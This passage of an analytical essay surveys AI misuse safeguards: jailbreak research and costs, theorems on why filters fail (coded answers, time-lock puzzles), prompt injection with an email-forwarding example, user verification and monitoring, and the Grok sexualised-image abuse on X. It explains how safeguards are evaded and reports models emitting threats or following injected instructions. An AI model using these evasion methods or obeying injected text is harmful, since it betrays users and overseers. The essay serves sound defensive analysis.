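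The 43% is the most dramatic result among the fifteen pairings. Mistral 7B, another weaker model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%, and Llama 2 13B never got above 4%. The weaker model seems to benefit most when it is just short of the skill it needs.

The exact rates are uncertain because Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the programs instead of security experts, and an AI model wrote the problems. But these limitations don't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 3% and 43%. The researchers also found that combining models raised success rates in other tasks, including writing manipulative social media posts, and that a weak model could divide up a task without human help. Success tended to rise with the quality of both models. All of these models are now far out of date, so the numbers are a poor guide to today's rates,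 but that is no reason to think the problem has shrunk.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's own monitoring. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, reports that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. The paper describes what happens in practice but does not measure how often it happens.

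Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in combination as well as individually, and keep testing after release. A model that was safe when released may become unsafe once people can combine it with newer open-weight models.

### What theorists have proved about filters and training

Several groups have tried to prove that some safeguards cannot work perfectly. Their theorems follow from their assumptions, so most of the dispute is about how closely those assumptions match real systems.

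Glukhov and colleagues asked whether a filter could recognise forbidden content by its meaning instead of by particular words. They began with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result showing that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way (apart from trivial cases). Whether code is malicious is a question of this kind. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically cover real ones. It also does not rule out a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write.

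Their other proof covers answers of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that a user describes, and a filter checks only the answers. Any innocent-looking answer then stands for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that must stop forbidden content in every code, with no information about which codes the user knows, therefore has to block everything or nothing.

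This requires a model that follows such instructions without error, which the models of 2023 often could not do. Glukhov and colleagues expected that connecting models to software tools would change that. The proof does not cover a filter that reads the user's instructions along with the answer, though divided tasks remain a problem for such a filter. I think stopping every conceivable disguise is a far stricter standard than a developer needs to meet to reduce harm.

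Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training instead of filters. They treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

**P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊**

The weight α is the badly behaved part's share before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training can make α tiny, but the theorem assumes that it stays above zero. Prompt text typical of the badly behaved part raises that part's share and makes more such text likely. If each sentence of this kind multiplies the odds of the badly behaved part by e^β, about (1/β) × ln(1/α) sentences are enough to give the two parts equal shares, and a somewhat longer prompt makes the bad behaviour dominate.

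Making a harmful behaviour rarer gives developers little protection, because the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 7/β sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for the models they examined, so the attacker would have to add less than a sentence and a half. A protective system prompt also lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, but only by a finite amount.

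In an experiment with a Llama 2 chat model, researchers estimated that about three sentences would be needed to bring out disagreeable behaviour, and the observed figure was similar. They could not extract the model's real badly behaved part, so they substituted a copy trained to be disagreeable. Rudeness is also easier to bring out than expertise, because a prompt that makes a model willing to help with a weapon does not give it knowledge it lacks. The theorem behind the estimate covers only the model, and a separate classifier might block the prompt before the model receives it.

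Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) examined that last possibility in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Developers usually want a filter that is smaller and faster than the model it guards, since it has to check every request. Ball and colleagues proved that harmful requests can get past such a filter if they are hidden using time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool. These puzzles are quick to create but take anyone else a set amount of computing time to solve. In their construction, an ordinary-looking prompt conceals a puzzle with a harmful request inside. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, so no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell such prompts from innocent ones.

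The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved, and that the filter cannot examine the model's internal workings. It shows only that some model with this weakness exists. Ball and colleagues constructed that model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they cite a flaw in the Ethereum cryptocurrency system that looked artificial until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a good reason to take theoretical weaknesses seriously, though one case is not enough to judge how many of them ever matter.

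Their theorem about filtering answers is more surprising, because it applies even to filters with more computing power than the model. But it assumes an equally artificial setup, in which a hypothetical judge decides what is harmful and neither the filter nor the model can consult that judge. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their proofs support this if "safe" means guaranteed against every attack, but they don't rule out a filter that stops 99% of real attempts.

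### Whether safety belongs to the model

If the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another, it may be a mistake to call a model itself safe or unsafe. According to Jones and colleagues, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety depends on the context in which people deploy a model. *AI governance challenges part 2*, from the European think tank CFG, similarly argues that the dangers of general abilities, such as understanding and writing text, depend on what people do with them.

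The argument fits the middle two of Anthropic's categories very well. Training cannot teach a model whether a hospital has authorised the person asking for help with breaking into its network, so someone outside the model has to check. Developers now make a similar point. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that "risk isn’t defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access.

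Context matters less at the extremes. A model that cannot find a difficult vulnerability can't find one for anyone, so passing a blocked request to a weaker model reduces risk regardless of who sent it. Extorting money from a hospital is illegitimate in almost any context. Before release, a developer can measure a model's capabilities and how reliably it refuses clearly harmful requests, but how much harm or good follows from them depends on the context.

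### Checking who is asking

If the text of a request doesn't reveal who is asking, a company can try to find out. For example, Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access:

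- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with an identity document and possibly a live photograph, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and is open only to organizations, with up to 75 users each. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.
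- Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users per organization. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Extortion, mass destruction of data and a few other activities remain forbidden at every level.

In April 2026, OpenAI began expanding a similar scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its more permissive models go to fewer people. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers in November. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions, and the company admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends the same general approach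 for specialised biology software, with stricter user checks for riskier tools.

Verification can remove false alarms without loosening the filter for the public. If security professionals sent 8,000 of the 9,999 wrongly blocked requests in the earlier example, verifying all those professionals would leave about 2,000 false alarms. The classifier would still catch as many harmful requests from everyone else.

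Verified users can still have bad intentions, and criminals can steal their accounts. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to use measures such as multi-factor login and access keys that expire within a week. The scheme also restricts individuals to the lowest level and excludes the free version of Claude. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists further grounds for refusal, including an organization's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Any company that sets such entry requirements is partly deciding who can use these tools to defend themselves, although OpenAI has written that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

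### Watching the account

Companies can also look for patterns across many requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is three times as common from attackers as from other users. One such request raises the probability that the account belongs to an attacker to only about 3 in 10,000. Ten independent signals of that strength multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the probability to roughly 86%.

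In practice, signals are rarely independent. A penetration tester working on one project might produce all ten signals in an afternoon, so monitoring works better when the company also knows which accounts belong to verified professionals.

This kind of monitoring requires records, so Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5. It argued that it could not detect misuse spread across time and accounts if it analysed each interaction separately and discarded it immediately. Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers found the 30-day retention difficult to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise that lets eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

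This protects confidential material and should help a bank discover that someone has stolen an employee's login. It helps less when the customer is the culprit, because the warning goes to that customer. One company's monitoring also cannot reveal what a user does with another company's model, or with an open-weight model on a private computer, the arrangement that Jones and colleagues tested.

### Accepting imperfect filters

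Developers mostly respond to the impossibility results by not promising perfect safeguards. "We're not trying to block every single one of those misuses," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, adding that the company was aiming to block the most pernicious ones. Anthropic also removes users who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise describes a combination of training, blocking and monitoring.

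Combining imperfect safeguards can catch harmful projects that one alone would miss. If safety training, a classifier and account monitoring each miss 10% of harmful projects, and their misses are unrelated, only one project in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same projects, one in ten gets through. For a crude ransomware request, which each safeguard has a fair chance of catching, the rate may be closer to one in 1,000. But a project carefully divided into smaller requests looks harmless to both the model and the classifier, so detection depends mostly on account monitoring.

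## How users talk models out of their limits

Some people get past a model's safeguards by asking only for parts that look harmless. Others ask for what the model should refuse, and keep changing how they ask until it answers. The public has been doing this to chatbots for a decade. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and took it down within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. In February 2023 users got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions, and in long conversations it sometimes ended up producing threats or declarations of love. Microsoft capped conversations at five turns. The cap was crude but sensible, because much of the text a model works from in a long conversation has come from the user.

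### One channel for rules and requests

Most software keeps commands separate from data. If a customer types "delete all accounts" into the name field of a web form, a well-written program stores the text as a name and never treats it as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the earlier conversation as tokens in one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to rank the system prompt above the user's text, an ordering they call the instruction hierarchy. Because the model learns this ranking from examples, it may not always follow it.

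The model's own replies also become part of the text it continues. Once it has gone along with a small part of a request, a fuller answer becomes a more natural continuation, which may be why attacks over several turns often succeed where a single prompt fails. Cisco, the network equipment company, tested 15 models with both kinds of attack. Single prompts got past GPT-5.4's limits 2.74% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5's 2.19% of the time, while attacks over several turns succeeded 24.68% and 11.16% of the time. All three of Amazon's Nova models, however, held up better against the longer attacks. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by about 45 percentage points. Whoever builds a product on that model chooses the setting, and the product's users may never know whether reasoning is on.

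### Two ways in which safety training falls short

The usual explanation of jailbreaks dates from 2023, when Alexander Wei and colleagues traced them to two weaknesses: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, be helpful, and refuse to cause harm. These aims rarely conflict in everyday use. A jailbreak of this kind creates a situation in which refusing would mean doing badly at one of the other aims, and the model sometimes pursues that aim instead. More safety training makes the model more likely to refuse, but too much makes it refuse ordinary requests as well.

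Mismatched generalisation is a gap between what a model can understand and what its safety training covers. Pre-training takes in a large part of everything people have written, in many languages and formats. Safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them phrased in ordinary ways, so a model can understand and answer a request in a form that its safety training never covered. Greater ability can widen this gap. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read some disguised requests that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not, and Haiku was safer on those requests only because it didn't understand them.

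Later researchers have mostly documented the same problem on a larger scale. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, collected 67 known techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Developers tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks, so the team wrote new versions that relied on the same weaknesses. Blocking one wording therefore does little to protect a model.

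Attackers also have more to get past than in 2023, when persuading the model was often enough. In June 2026, Anthropic disputed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that an individual known as Pliny the Liberator had announced, with screenshots, shortly after the model's release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses still worked. It added that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading, but a model's refusals and the classifiers around it can fail separately.

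The classifiers, too, failed that same week. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that on June 12 the US government restricted Fable 5 over a different jailbreak, one involving cybersecurity. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

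### Instructions from somebody else

Someone other than the user can also manipulate the model. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. NIST also calls this agent hijacking, because it matters most for AI agents that work through other people's files and messages. The user is then the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to a stranger, and the assistant does so.

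Prompt injection, like many jailbreaks, works because instructions and data share one channel. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps less here, since an injected request can be an ordinary one, such as forwarding an invoice, that is wrong only because of who made it. In 2025 a prompt injection flaw named EchoLeak allowed outsiders to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user doing anything, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Cross also reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of attempts to override its instructions directly and 97.13% of attempts through outside material. The attempts through outside material therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often, at 2.87% compared with 0.01%.

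The best models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published results from one benchmark. Against Claude Opus 5, a single injection succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time. The same rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 16.5% of the time. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included, but it also found the new model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

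Models did much worse in other tests. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) ran eight leading models as office assistants through 147 scenarios, and every frontier model failed most of them. Cohen and Segal work for a company that sells AI security, so their results call for some caution, but scenarios modelled on actual office work may also be harder than a general benchmark. Models are hard to compare because developers don't publish the same results. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published success rates for repeated attempts against Opus 4.8, OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

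Schneier says prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though specific cases are getting easier to block. A commenter on his post objected that the paper behind the general claim is about jailbreaks, and that a model built to separate trusted from untrusted text might avoid the problem. That may be right, but the leading models all process both kinds of text as a single stream of tokens. Until that changes, the safest course for operators is to limit what an assistant can do after it reads untrusted text, such as by requiring the user's approval before it sends anything.

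### What persistence buys

A model that blocks 99.9% of jailbreak attempts is still likely to fail if a user makes thousands of them. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, this is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000, which a program can send in an afternoon.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and it often overstates how well repeated attempts work. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every request has that chance, or that one request in ten has a 1% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, 1,000 attempts at each request would eventually succeed with about 10% of the requests, not 63%. The injection results that Schneier published show this effect. With independent attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% would have grown to about 38% within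 15 tries, but the observed figure was 20.0%. For Opus 5, the calculation gives 3.0%, and the observed figure was 2.0%.

Simply repeating a harmful request is an especially weak way to get a model to answer it. Timm and colleagues sent 360 harmful requests to four models ten times each, without any jailbreak. Only 17 of the 1,440 model-request pairs produced a usable answer in any of the ten tries, and 15 of those 17 involved Grok 4.5. Fable 5's filters blocked every request before the model generated anything, and repeating a request does not get it past a filter that always recognises it.

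Users also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, and 2.8% of the messages broke through. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. The comparison is rough because many of the others probably gave up early. Still, a small group with skill or patience evidently accounts for all the successes. The calculation underestimates that group's chances, which rise as they learn from each refusal.

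SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. A failed attempt to get around a model's limits is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the same attempt will fail on another day.

Account bans limit the number of attempts, *n*. If a company closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban. Raising that to 63% takes 1,000 attempts, or 50 accounts. At $20 each, the accounts cost $1,000, which wouldn't stop a criminal group, but they are much harder to get if each requires a different identity document. Bans also give attackers a reason to practise on an unmonitored model and use only their best attempts on the monitored one. They do almost nothing against prompt injection, because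 the attacker's text arrives through the victim's account.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Timm and colleagues measured how much effort this kind of search takes in practice. They prepared 1,500 jailbreak templates, each of which can carry any request. A program assembled 1,000 at random from the 67 techniques, and one experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions, reviewed by outside experts, whose answers have little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose.

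Running every template on every request would have been too expensive, so the team worked in stages. A template first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of another 24. The team ran the templates that passed both stages on all 72 requests for that area. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of those, in at least one area. Someone can reuse a jailbreak that meets this demanding standard throughout a long project, unlike a trick that once made a chatbot say something offensive.

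| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist | 0 |

Expertise made a large difference. Random assembly produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in 6% of cases, while the expert's choices did so in 77%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 2% and 46%. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas, the two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use a cheap automated test to find where a model is weak.

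A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Ten of the expert's templates were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as before, or more, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. Only biology seems to have been fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had no universal jailbreaks in this test either.

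The dollar figures are usage fees divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts. A second method estimates the cost of finding and confirming one universal jailbreak. In four of the five areas, the estimate is between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology it is above $14,000 for both. The overall ranking stays the same. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as drawing out harmful information in every area tested. That goes further than the technical report, which counts jailbreaks that work in a single area and has no universal one for Grok 4.5 in biology.

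Such jailbreaks may exist even where the test found none. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random templates works, probably fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations do. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues also excluded every method that adapts to the model's responses, although they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The automated graders missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that people recognised, so the true counts are probably higher. The team tested only chat, without tools, and judged whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct.

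FAR.AI has also worked on some of these defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on its website, a researcher describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find attacks on their safeguards and fix the weaknesses. If those attacks resembled the ones in the leaderboard, the two companies had already had a chance to prepare for them. That would make the comparison a little less neutral, but it would also suggest that this kind of testing works.

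### How much ability survives

A model that has to decode a disguised request or keep up an elaborate pretence has less capacity left for the task. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the jailbreak tax. Until recently, defenders could hope that the tax was high enough for many successful jailbreaks to produce little of use.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost when jailbroken, using 28 jailbreaks from outside testers, government institutes and published papers. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. For every jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting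 lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without one on all five tests.

The tax varies by task. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one closest to plain recall. In a preliminary trial in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had to carry out a longer task as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Real misuse probably resembles that trial more than a multiple-choice exam, so the 7.7% figure may understate the loss in practice. The study also covered only one developer's models. Still, the direction of the results is clear enough, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

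The most worrying result came from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for inputs a classifier misjudges. On the three models that Anthropic's classifiers protected, it got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier while reducing the model's ability by less than 5%. The other jailbreaks that often got through weakened the model more. Timm and colleagues left out this and other adaptive methods, so the attacks that Fable 5 withstood did not include the strongest one known against Anthropic's classifiers. Fable 5 is a newer model with stricter filters, and neither study shows how it would have fared against this attack.

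### Why several layers raise the price

An attacker who faces only a model has to find wording that the model can interpret and will comply with. If there is a filter on requests, that wording must also look harmless. If there is a filter on answers, the reply must look harmless too, while still containing what the attacker wants. Some developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or the activity inside its network. Timm and colleagues think monitoring the reasoning is promising, because a user can ask for an answer in code or in an obscure language but has less control over how the model reasons.

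The effect on an attacker's budget is easy to calculate:

**cost of a find = cost of testing one candidate ÷ share of candidates that work**

For Grok 4.5, testing a candidate cost about $3.65 and 6.3% of random candidates worked, so finding one that worked cost about $58 on average. If its developer added a layer that stopped 19 of every 20 working candidates, that cost would rise to about $1,160. A second, equally effective layer would raise it to $23,200, more than the lower bound for Fable 5. As with any combination of safeguards, this holds only if the layers miss different attacks.

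In the leaderboard's supporting data, when the team sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, filters in front of Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost none of the others. Grok 4.5's filters blocked about four-fifths of the biology requests, some of the chemistry ones and few of the rest. Biology is also the only area in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. That pattern is consistent with the filters having made the difference, though both companies may also have trained their models harder on biology. Filters can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped few requests about chemistry or explosives and the system still resisted jailbreaking.

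More layers also mean more chances to block harmless users. The leaderboard didn't measure this, so a developer could improve its position by refusing more requests of every kind, for example with a wide safety margin. For biology, SecureBio tracks both how often models allow harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of SecureBio's harmless prompts through October 2026, and 57% in early November.

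### Newer models, and the gap between developers

All four models in the main comparison now have successors. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reports that single attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeed 1.4% and 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% with GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates aren't comparable to FAR.AI's numbers, because one successful answer is far easier to get than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak rated critical on the company's severity scale.

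Grok may have improved the most. In August 2026 the security company F5 ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last (F5, 2026). A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, slightly above Claude Opus 5. F5 uses different attacks from FAR.AI, so this doesn't prove that the $58 weakness is gone. But Grok's rise is consistent with FAR.AI's view that the weak models needed only defences that competitors had already published and deployed.

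People who work on jailbreaks often say that no model is fully robust, and the evidence supports them. Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, concluded in June that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Anthropic has since added a new classifier, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking and Gray Swan's figures also support this conclusion. In the November contest, contestants broke even the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts. Success rates in contests show no obvious trend towards zero. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts in the spring of 2025, or 3.4%, compared with 2.8% in November 2026, though the tasks and models were different.

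Developers are in different positions. A bored teenager could spend $58, but spending more than $14,000 takes a budget and a plan. Most people who try to misuse a model are presumably not prepared to spend thousands of dollars or learn a new skill, and against them an imperfect defence can be nearly as good as a perfect one. The saying is most relevant to the few attackers who would do whatever it takes, and they matter a great deal for harms that require only one success.

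The gap also limits what a careful developer can achieve alone. Attackers can try several models, so they face only the lowest jailbreak price among those able to do the job. In July 2026, by FAR.AI's second estimate, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost at most $206 in every area tested except biology. Outside biology, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards therefore raised an attacker's cost only for tasks that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not manage, and for people who never thought of switching. An attacker willing to use a somewhat weaker model could avoid the cost of a jailbreak by downloading an open-weight model and retraining it to stop refusing.

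## How easy access multiplies misuse

Much misuse involves no jailbreak. In the winter of 2025–26, people on the social network X made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of strangers, with requests as plain as "put her in a bikini". According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, they did not need to get around any safeguard. When plain requests work, the amount of misuse depends mostly on how many people try and how often, and both depend on access.

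### Four things that access changes

A tool can become easier to misuse because it takes less skill, each attempt costs less, more people can reach it, or its results spread faster. These changes often happen together, but they affect different factors in the number of successful misuses (people who try × attempts per person per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days until the fix).

| What changes | Example | Factor it moves |
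|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Typing a sentence replaces years of practice with photo-editing software | People who try, and a beginner's chance of success |
| Cost per attempt | An edit is free and takes seconds | Attempts per person per day |
| Number of people who can reach the tool | A button appears in an app that millions already use | People who try |
| Speed of spread | The result is public as soon as it exists | Harm per success, which the formula leaves out; also people who try and days until the fix |

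More people can misuse a tool when it takes less skill to use or when more people have access to it, and either can change without the other. Anyone can buy Photoshop, but few people can make a convincing fake nude with it. An image model that works from one-line requests takes no skill to use, but at most 500 people can misuse it if only 500 invited testers have access.

Misuse takes time and effort as well as money. Suppose a man spends an hour a day harassing people. If making a fake by hand takes him an hour, he can make one a day, but if generative AI cuts that to thirty seconds, he can make 120. Trying again after a poor result also takes him almost no time or effort.

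Faster spread makes each success more harmful. A picture that appears under the victim's own post does far more damage than one that stays on its maker's phone, though each counts as one success. Public results, like jailbreaks posted online, also attract imitators, but they can bring a fix sooner. Some experienced abusers understood that publicity could bring a fix. Indicator, a newsletter about online deception, quotes one on Telegram who complained that people using Grok openly under women's posts would ruin it for everyone and should keep to private groups.

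### From four steps to one on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users can mention Grok in a reply to anybody's post, and its answer appears publicly in the same thread, along with any image it generates.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the steps people used to follow to make and post a sexual fake of a real person. They had to find a capable tool, obtain a picture of the target and upload it, generate the fake in private, and then post it elsewhere. On X, the tool, the photographs and the audience were already in one place, so a user could do all of this with a single reply. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts.

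One of the targets was a 23-year-old student who had posted a photograph of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. A stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second stranger asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She told Bloomberg that she and her friends reported the images to X and that she never received a response. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reprints the full Bloomberg story.

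Grok could do this long before the surge. In May 2025, Newcombe reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok would not make people entirely nude but would answer "remove her clothes" with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini. Dozens of users appeared to be making such requests at the time.

The feature then became easier to find. X's phone app had offered Grok editing behind a press-and-hold menu since at least April 2025, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025). Roboin reported on 26 December that the web version now had a button that appeared when the mouse passed over a picture, including ones other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, dates the new editing feature's launch to 29 December.

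Two days later, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

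### What the restrictions changed

On 9 January 2026 (8 January according to the *Times*), X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

The paywall reduced access but did not remove the ability to make the images. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for that status, had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues report a significant fall, although 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky".

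The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half at the end of December to below 10% by 13–14 January. That suggests X had started to change what Grok would do as well as who could use it. If the number of images fell to 22% of its earlier level and the share of revealing ones fell to a fifth of its earlier level, the number of revealing images fell to roughly 4% of what it had been. This calculation is rough, but it shows how the effects of two partial restrictions multiply.

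With the restrictions in place, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

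### Counting the images

Several groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. Their figures differ partly because they counted different things.

| Estimate | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million, over 11 days from 29 December | Photorealistic people in sexual situations, underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
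| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
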